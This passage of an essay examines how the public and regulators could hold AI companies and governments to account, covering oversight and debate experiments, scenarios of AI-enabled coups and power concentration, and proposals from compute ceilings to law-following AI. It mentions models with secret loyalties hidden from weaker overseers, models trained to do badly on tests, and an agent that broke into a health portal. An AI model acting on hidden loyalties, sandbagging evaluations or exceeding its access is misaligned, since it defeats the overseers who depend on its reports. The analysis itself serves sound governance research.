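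Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. A single adviser, who defended the wrong answer in half the cases, made no significant difference (accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent). Groups did better than individuals when the researchers combined their answers and gave more weight to confident people, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

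The improvement is real, but guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. A regulator that was right 58 per cent of the time would reassure few people, and even the best groups were wrong about a third of the time. Confidence helped somewhat to identify the reliable judgments. Of the people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate, 74 per cent were right.

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges. When they had not planted any beliefs beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though this could have been chance. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than they corrected a wrong one (25.8 against 17.7 per cent in three-judge panels). The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models.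 An overseer who automates the judging should therefore not expect much from running the same model several times.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles with answers a computer can check. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a weaker one judged whether it was correct, with or without a critic that could agree or disagree. In three of the five model pairings, the critic raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points, mostly because judges endorsed fewer wrong solutions.

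One of these pairings poses a problem for Rost's argument. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 per cent of the logic puzzles on its own, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 per cent. Yet Flash was considerably better at judging the stronger model's solutions when it had a critic's help, so a judge can evaluate at least some work that it could not do itself.

But the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairings where the critic made no difference. Elasky and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. If it holds more widely, a weak overseer needs a critic skilled at examining the system in question, and giving overseers strong AI of their own is a separate remedy with its own difficulties.

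People can also catch mistakes that a second AI would miss, because their errors overlap less with an AI's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that committees of people were right 62.5 per cent of the time on questions about AI safety, and an AI model 65.3 per cent. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two AI models. Someone who always knew whether to believe the committee or the model would have been right more than 76 per cent of the time. People did relatively well on cases of deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its makers' aims, and an advantage there is useful for human overseers.

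Nobody knows in advance which of the two to believe. Showing people the AI's answers changed their accuracy by only a few points, up or down. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which collected ratings from more than 420 people, found that one form of AI assistance significantly improved their accuracy when the AI was right but didn't meaningfully help when it was wrong. People deferred to it too readily. This is a serious problem for oversight, which matters most when the system is mistaken or misleading.

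None of these experiments involved superhuman AI. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how oversight fares as the gap in strength between the overseer and the system it oversees widens. They measured how well models of different strengths played four games that pit an overseer against such a system, and fitted curves to the results. They expressed the gap in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as the weaker player. They then considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Across a gap of 400 Elo points, the best possible chain succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in the debate game and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent in the other three. Success rates were lower still when the system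 at the top was stronger.

Though games and quizzes with two possible answers are crude stand-ins for regulation, the results fit a weaker version of Rost's claim. Justification gets less reliable as the intelligence gap between the actor's AI and its overseers grows, but it doesn't fail as soon as the AI is smarter, particularly if someone competent argues the other side.

### How quickly could the gap grow?

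A company whose AI is only a few months ahead might soon become too powerful to hold to account. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. That works while several companies have similarly capable systems. It might stop working once AI does most of the research that improves AI, because progress could then become so fast that the same lead in time becomes a much larger lead in capability.

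Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If research at both companies became ten times faster, the same three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The rival's models, and any regulator that relied on them, might then be no match for the leader's systems. Cotra imagines a case in which the public would have to rely on Claude itself for protection from Claude.

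The company could then turn its lead into power in two ways. It could sell its AI to the police and the army until they depended on it completely, while training the AI to obey the company's chief executive. Or it could keep the best system to itself and use it to develop weapons.

Cotra notes that the leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have been within a few months of one another for a couple of years. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single index, and *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* gave Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, against 169 for the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, that five-point lead amounts to roughly four months. But eight days after Fable's release, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's latest model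 had roughly tied Fable.

This is reassuring about the present but has little bearing on Cotra's scenario, in which the companies stay close together until progress accelerates. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the risk that AI concentrates power among very few people, notes that companies already use some models internally without releasing them.

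Whether progress will accelerate that much is uncertain. According to 80,000 Hours, the gap could stay small if there is no runaway acceleration, if the acceleration ends quickly and others catch up, or if commercial competition keeps giving everyone access to strong models. Cotra says only that there is a good chance the leader will pull far ahead, and that this depends on how fast AI research speeds up.

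### Why rulers have needed other people

A sanction works only if other people will carry it out, or if the actor needs something that they can withhold. Rost gives the example of the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency with full authority for at most six months. Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes this to his circumstances as well as his character. A dictator had only a limited advantage over other Romans, who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't.

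Modern rulers also depend on others. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, run offices and fight. A state that wanted capable workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Most tax collection relies on people paying more or less willingly, since no government could force everyone at once. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services.

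A ruler who depends on soldiers and police can't treat them too badly, or harm the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow him or stand aside while others did. They can also refuse particular orders. As a last resort, everyone else can strike or revolt, which is why Pettit puts so much weight on a public that is ready to resist.

These ties mean that no one has ever ruled alone, though they have never guaranteed good government. Many dictators have lasted for decades by keeping a few generals and officials happy. 80,000 Hours points out that large projects of any kind also depend on many people's cooperation. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Their leaders have to persuade many people that the work is acceptable, or at least worth the wages.

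### How AI could end that need

AI that can do these people's jobs would take away their power to refuse. Forethought's report on coups calls the first of its three dangers *singular loyalty*. Human workers divide their loyalties between a leader, the law, colleagues and family, but an AI workforce could be loyal to one person. A ruler with such a workforce could put down a revolt without asking any soldier to fire on a crowd. He could ignore a general strike if machines kept the power stations running. He could also do without the human supporters who had helped him take power.

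This can begin without a plot. In one of the report's scenarios, tension with a rival country leads officials to buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. In the rush, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. In some circumstances, the robots will carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. A coup may not require replacing every soldier, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army stayed out of it.

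The second danger is the secret loyalties that make disclosure so difficult. The third is that a few people could have *exclusive access* to systems that are superhuman at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. Each danger makes the others worse. For example, an executive with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide loyalties so well that weaker systems wouldn't find them.

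Kulveit and colleagues worry about a slower process that nobody has to intend. As AI does more of the work, taxes come increasingly from AI companies and less from wages, so a government loses a selfish reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy and content. They compare this with *rentier states*, which live on oil revenue or similar income, need little from most of their people and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Meanwhile, AI takes over more of the work of the police and the civil service. Each change may be popular, because crime falls and offices answer faster, and governments that hold back may fall behind rival states. Elections continue, but the winners rely on AI for advice, for drafting laws and eventually for explaining what the law is.

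The comparison with oil states gives some grounds for hope. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. A government can keep habits and institutions that it no longer needs for revenue, at least for a time. But Norway still depends on its citizens to staff its army and ministries. The worry is that AI could end a government's dependence on its citizens for revenue, soldiers and officials all at once.

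*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios like this one for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. The criticism is fair, because people who lose their jobs can still block roads and, for a while, vote for parties that promise to stop AI. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies grow richer and more influential in the same period, and that AI may make protest easier to predict and prevent. The outcome would depend largely on whether people react while their refusal to cooperate can still hurt the government.

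### Companies, rulers and the public

Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up in control of humanity's future, meaning that they can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove them.

The figure assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century, and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Torges counts only cases in which someone deliberately takes power, so the figure leaves out the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It also depends on his fairly uncertain estimate that a country has roughly a 70 per cent chance of gaining a large enough advantage to defeat or dominate all the others.

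Torges says the estimates are partly guesses. He gave each route to power a probability range, using his own intuition and a simple model that also takes intuitions as inputs. For example, he gave the route in which an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI a chance of 2 to 10 per cent. He then added up the midpoints of the ranges, so the exact total means little. His ranking of the routes is more useful because he gives reasons for it, which a reader can accept without accepting the numbers.

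Torges estimates that more than half the risk involves a head of government, while routes through the leaders of AI companies account for only about 8 percentage points. The main reason is that a company's own government would notice its growing power and be able to stop it. The company's offices and data centres stand on some state's territory and its staff can go to prison, so courts and police still have considerable power over it.

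Both parts of that reason could fail. A government *sees* a company becoming too powerful only if disclosure works, and a company that keeps its best systems to itself may look weaker than it is. A government has the *means* to stop the company only while it doesn't need the company's help to do so. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* describes a report warning that Western governments increasingly depend on private AI firms for security capabilities. If that dependence became complete, the state would be in the situation Cotra describes, having to use a company's AI against the company itself. For now, governments still have the advantage because their armies don't run on one company's software.

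The public has no comparable advantage over the government. Citizens control it through elections, courts and the threat of resistance, which work only if people inside the state cooperate. Soldiers have to accept an election result, and officials have to obey a judge. If AI replaces these people, the state grows stronger against both companies and citizens. Citizens could then lose control of the government even if it strictly supervised every AI company in the country.

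Pettit's scheme, in which the public controls companies mainly by controlling the government, does not protect against this. If citizens lose control of the government, it can use its power over companies as it likes. A ruler could order a company to cut off his opponents, and a company that obeyed every regulation would have to comply.

In one of the two largest routes on Torges's list, a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company, which removes even the rivalry between state and company. The company supplies the AI, and the government that should have stopped it doesn't want to. In the other, an autocracy overtakes the democracies. Its leader already faces few checks at home and could fairly easily take direct control of AI that the country's companies develop.

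If such a state pulled far ahead, other states would also lose most of their means of punishing it. They can impose sanctions on a country that needs their trade, or threaten it if it fears their armies. A country whose AI let it outproduce and outfight all the others would have less to fear from either, even if it were a democracy.

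## Would strong AI in the hands of overseers and the public restore control?

In the debate experiments, a weak AI judge could sometimes assess a stronger system's answers when a capable critic helped it. If the same is true of regulators, they could keep an AI company accountable for longer with AI about as good as the company's own. Some proposals aim to give regulators such AI, while others would change whom the company's AI obeys or who can stop the company from using it.

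### Selling outsiders the company's best model

Cotra proposes two rules. The first would require AI companies to sell anyone access to every model they use internally. She also considers keeping several companies equally advanced, but a close race leaves them less time for safety work and is hard to engineer. The access rule would let one company lead in research as long as everyone else can pay to use its models.

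The rule would mainly restore justification. An auditor could use the company's own best model to look for flaws in the company's account, and a hospital facing a cut-off could use it to prepare a challenge. Disclosure would improve too, because a company could no longer keep its strongest system to itself while outsiders tested a weaker one.

But outsiders who can buy the same model can't necessarily use it as much. A company with hundreds of thousands of chips can run far more copies than a regulator can pay for. It could also set a price that nobody can afford, so the rule would have to cover prices.

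A bigger difficulty is that "anyone" includes criminals and hostile governments. Companies train their public models to refuse certain requests about weapons and hacking. If a company's staff use a version without those restrictions, outsiders don't have the same model, and some of them would misuse it if they did. Selling the unrestricted version only to regulators, auditors and vetted researchers seems a reasonable compromise, though most of the public would have no part in the checking.

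An overseer who rents the model also has to trust it. A model secretly loyal to the company's chief executive would be a poor tool for inspecting the company. Cotra's second rule addresses this problem.

### Training models to obey the law

The second rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors call such systems law-following AI. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to their users only within the law and refuse illegal orders.

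If the AI that replaced soldiers and clerks could refuse illegal orders as they can, this would partly restore the cooperation that sanctions depend on. A court could still count on something inside the organisation to follow its rulings.

The rule restrains power only as far as the law does. A company can often legally cut off a customer or double its prices, and law-following AI would help it do so. A ruler with a compliant parliament can also change the law first. Most presidents who tried to outstay their term limits did this, so a law-following army might well have served them. And when a president and a court disagree about what the law requires, the AI has to be told whose interpretation to follow, which gives a good deal of power to whoever writes that instruction.

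Cotra says both her rules need a third party to verify compliance, but she doesn't say who it would be or what it could do to a company that cheated. This third party would have to examine the training process as well as the finished model, because tests of the model might miss a well-hidden loyalty. In republican terms, a model that refuses illegal orders is an external check on the chief executive only if he can't retrain it.

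### Enforcers the company cannot dismiss

Hall (2026), in *The Enlightened Absolutists*, objects that AI companies can rewrite their own constraints. Hall is a political economist who has helped Meta design oversight of its content moderation. Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for its Claude models, which tells them to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. Hall admires the document but says it isn't a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can change it at any time. He compares the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, who believed in religious tolerance and the abolition of torture but left no structure that bound his successors. He thinks OpenAI's and Google's equivalent documents have the same weakness.

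Hall wants constraints to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that the powerful party does better by keeping them than by breaking them. His example comes from Douglass North and Barry Weingast's account of England. Before 1688 the Crown often changed or violated the terms of its loans, so lenders were wary and credit was expensive. After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's assent for major changes to taxes or loan terms. Parliament in turn committed itself to funding the state, and it could credibly threaten to remove a king who broke the bargain.

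As a first step, Hall proposes that Anthropic set up an outside board of five to seven members, whose only job would be to prevent a dictatorship by the company, a government or the AI itself. A contract would guarantee the board access to safety evaluations, deployment decisions and internal deliberations. The board could delay any deployment by 90 days for an independent review, either by its own vote or after a petition from employees. Without that power, Hall says, the board should at least be able to warn the public.

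The board would mainly improve disclosure, because it would see much of what insiders see. It would also have a modest sanction, since a 90-day delay in deployment is long for a company whose rivals are only a few months behind. But the delay might not stop the company from using the model internally, and secret internal use is one of the dangers Cotra worries about.

Hall's board isn't self-enforcing by the standard he takes from English history. Parliament controlled money that the Crown needed, whereas the board would control nothing that the company needs. If the company locked it out, the board would have to sue, so the enforcer would be a court. Hall's suggestion that an insurer could hold the audit rights comes closer to being self-enforcing. If large customers refused to deal with an uninsured company, it would lose business as soon as the insurer withdrew. This works only while the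 company needs customers, and a company strong enough to overpower a government might not.

Hall accepts that no outside body yet has the technical skill to evaluate the most advanced models. He also expects companies to worry that rivals will overtake them, so he suggests that a company promise to accept outside reviewers who can halt its work, once its main competitors do the same. He thinks the constraints must be in place before the capability arrives, and Icardi thinks much the same about limits on wealth.

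### Dividing the power to enforce

A powerful company may capture a single overseer, so some proposals divide the job. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) apply the separation of powers to four actors: the people, the state, enterprises and certain advanced AI systems. They map how economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power flows among the four, and want several centres of authority, arranged somewhat like a federation, to check one another. They object that existing law treats AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, so regulators tend to examine a system when a company deploys it, after the important design choices have already shifted power.

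Dividing enforcement among several bodies mostly restores the power to sanction a company, because a company that wins over one body still has to face the others. It would help much less if they all relied on the same company's AI for their analysis. Counting AI as a separate actor is also risky, because a model that its maker can retrain doesn't check the maker's power and might just give the company double representation. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues do not treat AI systems as persons, and say only that such systems now function as centres of power. They also say that their scheme assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, so it offers little against a ruler who has already made the courts ineffective.

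*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) lists more concrete ways to divide enforcement in the United States. Citizens could sue to enforce safety rules, as they can under environmental laws, and state attorneys general could enforce federal requirements. If an agency missed a deadline, default rules in the statute would take effect automatically, as Congress arranged for hazardous waste. Kornbluh wants these safeguards partly because the Supreme Court now lets the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will.

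The federal government's AI testing centre shows how exposed a single body can be. It is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Kornbluh puts its budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Even if Cotra's first rule were in force, a centre that small would probably struggle to rent enough AI to keep up with one leading company.

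### Spreading the ownership

People can also control a company by owning it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes this for companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means roughly AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security. Private investors and governments around the world would buy shares in the leading company or companies, perhaps with a limit of about 20 per cent for any one country. The government of the country where a company is based could still block unsafe products or stop the company from developing stronger models, but it would promise not to nationalise the company. The company would place some of its data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host government broke its promise.

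Shareholders can question executives and vote them out, so the scheme provides a forum and a sanction. It is also one of the few proposals that give foreigners some power over a company in a leading state.

The republican objection is that the votes go to people with money. Bostrom notes that the richest 1 per cent own almost half of the world's wealth, and admits that each person in a poor country would have very little influence. He replies that the realistic alternatives are worse. If the United States nationalised the leading company, the 95.8 per cent of humanity who live elsewhere would have no stake. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He puts it at about 0.96 for nationalisation and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership.

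These numbers are more persuasive about profits than about control, because a company could easily separate the two. Bostrom suggests classes of shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. If a founder owned 1 per cent of the shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founder would have about 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only an illustration and that voting rights should ideally be widely spread. But a few people already hold controlling stakes in Google's parent company and in Meta, and have no obvious reason to give them up.

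One version of the scheme would also make the leading company harder to control, because governments would help it gain a big lead, for example by restricting its rivals' access to chips and waiving antitrust enforcement. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI advances very fast, so he considers putting government representatives inside the company or forming a public-private partnership. That might speed up oversight, but it would also bring the company closer to the head of government, and an alliance between them is one of the largest routes to extreme power on Torges's list.

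### What exists in December 2026

American companies still rely mainly on September's voluntary White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that each company sets up: internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

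*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates the companies have since agreed on. The internal team and the auditor are due by the end of December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board committee's first compliance review by that January date, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord could improve disclosure within each company, but it leaves the consequences to the company's own board.

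Voluntary disclosure to outsiders has been slow. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. A legal duty to report, with a penalty for delay, would have given it a reason to disclose the breach sooner.

Congress is considering three stronger proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

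Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November. He rejects a general pause but wants to slow development. His plan would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and let the government block internal training and use as well as releases. Companies would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve its successors, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The plan would also keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause and leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) supports both of these provisions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

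| Arrangement | Who examines the models | Who could impose a consequence |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | The company's own team and an auditor it hires | The company's board |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Independent verification organisations | The government, by blocking dangerous models, though without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Independent verification organisations | The government, by refusing the approval a model needs before release |
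| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary, by blocking a release, and courts, through liability |
| Amodei's plan (outline) | Evaluators inside the companies, plus government or licensed testers | The government, by blocking training, internal use or release, and courts, through liability |

Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators and will try a 14-day wait. But it is a little odd for a company to help write the rules that will bind it. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. The November principles look stronger, but Anthropic could still lobby for something weaker once Congress starts negotiating the details.

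The bills and Amodei's plan would all do far more than the accord to restore the ability to sanction those who misuse AI, at least when they are companies. They would do much less to restrain a head of government. The Commerce Secretary serves the president, so a president allied with one company could have its rivals' models blocked and its own left alone. The courts and the states offer some protection because the president doesn't command them. But the rules cover what AI companies build and release, so a president could use an approved model to persecute opponents while complying with nearly all of them.

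### A fixed deadline in a faster race

A waiting period gives reviewers a fixed number of days, but the amount they have to review depends on how fast AI improves. If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will rise by about 2.3 points in 60 days and 3.5 in 90. Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by 5 points, so the best score would usually rise less during a review of either length than it did with that one release.

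If progress became three times as fast, the best score would rise by about 7 points in 60 days and 10 in 90. By the time the reviewers reported on a model, the company might have a newer one with a bigger lead over it than Fable had over the previous record holder. A clean report would therefore be less informative about what the company was building. Successive models would also differ more, so reviewers would have about three times as much new capability to examine in the same number of days. To keep spending roughly 26 days on each point, they would need 180 to 270 days for a jump of 7 to 10 points.

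Better AI tools would speed up some of the work, but they would help less with staff interviews, tests of how a model behaves over several weeks, and decisions that a person has to make. If the reviewers' best tool were the last model they had approved, it would be 7 to 10 points behind the one they were examining, rather than 2 or 3. The index is only a rough guide, because even a small rise could include one very dangerous ability, and most of a large rise could be harmless.

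Legislation may also take effect too slowly to keep up with AI progress. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. By then the best score would have risen 21 points at the current pace, or 63 at three times that pace. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt development, which would reduce the problem but leave a great deal to one official's judgement.

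A waiting period also slows the company down, though perhaps not by much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The delay is limited because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, so they aren't independent. But they suggest that the wait alone would add much less than the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the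 risk.

A regulator could instead set the limit in points, for example by barring any company from going more than 3.5 points beyond the last model the reviewers had approved. At today's pace a company would use up that allowance in 90 days. At three times that pace it would do so in 30 days, and would then have to stop until the reviewers caught up. The SAFE AI Act would permit something like this, because it would let the federal testing centre hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities".

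### Where control turns into a ceiling

A limit on how far a company may go beyond its last approved model applies however well the company has behaved. So does Cotra's first rule, which requires a company to sell every model it uses. Under this rule, a company can make its models as capable as it likes, but it can't use a better model than its customers can buy. The rule therefore limits the company's *relative* advantage, and domination depends on that advantage if Pettit is right that domination always comes from a difference in resources.

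Guaranteeing equal access to the best models is gentler than making a company switch off its chips, because the public gets more use out of the models instead of less. But the company with the biggest data centres could still run the most copies. A real guarantee would also have to give others more compute or limit how much one company could keep, so the strongest form of democratic control already includes something very like a hard ceiling.

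## What would a ceiling on AI power measure, and who could enforce it?

A hard ceiling, set by law or treaty, could limit an actor's compute, its lead in capability, its share of economic output or its weapons. A ceiling works only if what it limits rises and falls with the actor's power and outsiders can check it without taking the actor's word.

### What to measure

A ceiling on an actor's *lead in capability* would come closest to measuring the power itself. An actor whose AI plans, persuades and hacks far better than anyone else's can probably interfere with people in most of the ways Pettit describes. But inspectors can test only the models they know about, and an actor that wants to look weak can train its models to do badly on the tests.

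*Share of output* is easier to check, because auditors and tax offices already examine companies' revenue, but it is a poor guide to power. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Yet *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. An army that uses AI, or a company that keeps its best AI to itself, may also earn nothing from it.

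Output matters more between countries, because differences in growth compound. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that if AI made the American economy grow by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, then after ten years the American economy would be nine times the size of China's, and America could easily crush China.

*Limits on weapons* restrict one state's ability to attack another, and inspectors can count large weapons such as warships. But these limits do little to restrain a ruler at home. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says nobody seriously worries that a president will use nuclear weapons to become a dictator. Superintelligence, he says, would be very effective in domestic politics. A list of banned weapons would also leave out any that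 AI had not yet invented.

*Compute* is the easiest of the four to count before anyone has used it. A company can't copy a chip the way it can secretly copy a model. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations (2025), and training a leading model takes thousands of them. But better algorithms can replace chips, which makes compute a weaker measure. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a company whose algorithms are a year ahead needs only a third as many chips as its rivals to reach the same capability.

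| What the ceiling limits | How well it tracks power | How easily outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in capability | Closely | Poorly, because actors can hide or disguise their best models |
| Share of compute | Loosely, because algorithms differ | Fairly well, at least for large data centres |
| Share of output | Late, and not at all for AI that earns nothing | Well for companies with audited accounts |
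| Weapons | Closely in war, poorly in domestic politics | Well for large hardware, poorly for software |

A limit on compute also has to specify whether it counts the compute a company owns, the compute it uses, or both. Google holds about 25 per cent of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, so it would exceed a 20 per cent cap on ownership. The same cap would not restrict OpenAI and Anthropic, which Epoch AI says rent almost all of their compute. A cap on use would cover OpenAI, whose share of the world's working AI compute was 10 to 15 per cent at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. But it would let a cloud company own any number of chips as long as it rented them out, and that company would have power over its customers if it could stop renting to them. A sensible ceiling would probably count both ownership and use.

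A ceiling could also limit how companies use their compute. Kokotajlo's group suggests that the United States could require AI companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and development. A company with a fifth of the world's compute could then use at most 4 per cent of the world total to build better AI. The rule would slow a leading company that was pulling away from its rivals, but it would not stop that company from renting a huge AI workforce to a single customer, such as a head of government.

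### Absolute limits

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets *absolute* limits, which stay the same however much compute anyone else has. It measures training runs in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need its approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

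These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the treaty would forbid anyone from retraining it from scratch. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need.

Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, and counting chips in absolute numbers makes sense for that purpose. They argue that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not only on their share of the world's total. If 100,000 chips are enough to build something catastrophic, they are dangerous even if everyone else has 100 million.

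But absolute limits weaken as algorithms improve. If the computation needed fell to a third each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and its makers would no longer need approval. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's leading models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The treaty would therefore restrict research on better algorithms too. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

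The treaty leaves a large gap in protection against domination. It stops anyone from training a model far better than everyone else's, but it doesn't limit how many chips an actor may use to run the models it allows. One company could own nine-tenths of all monitored chips and run nine-tenths of the world's AI workers without breaching the treaty.

A limit on one actor's *share* would close that gap, but nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for one. Goodman (2026), a law professor, comes fairly close in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*. She calls control over compute a tool of domination, but instead of a cap she proposes rules on fair access, a public supply of compute and disclosure of how much capacity each firm controls. American limits on chip sales to China restrict one country's share, but a ceiling would also have to bind the leader, and Anthropic supports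 the limits because it wants them to keep America ahead.

### How large a share is too large?

American law set its limits on bank mergers at 10 per cent, but there is no reason to think the same number would suit AI. One way to choose a number is to ask how big an actor can get before the others can no longer resist it. The calculation below is only an illustration and does not come from a published proposal.

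Suppose an actor holds a share *s* of the world's compute. The others hold 1 − *s*, but only a fraction *c* of that belongs to people or countries that can act together. They can match the actor only if

*s* ≤ *c*(1 − *s*), which means *s* ≤ *c*/(1 + *c*).

If everyone else can act together, *c* is 1 and the limit is 50 per cent. If the owners of only a quarter of the remaining compute can act together, the limit falls to 20 per cent.

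| Fraction of the others' compute that can act together | Limit for one actor | Limit if two actors might collude | Limit if the actor's algorithms are a year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (*c* = 1) | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Half (*c* = 0.5) | 33% | 17% | 14% |
| A quarter (*c* = 0.25) | 20% | 10% | 8% |

The basic limit assumes that power is proportional to compute, that everyone's chips and algorithms are equally good, that attack is no easier than defence, and that nobody has hidden chips. None of these assumptions is quite true. The last column relaxes the one about algorithms by counting each of the leader's chips as three, in line with the threefold yearly saving. If AI makes attack much easier than defence, as Scher and colleagues expect for some technologies, matching the leader won't be enough. But the others may not need to match it, since an actor may back down simply because it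 would lose too much by interfering.

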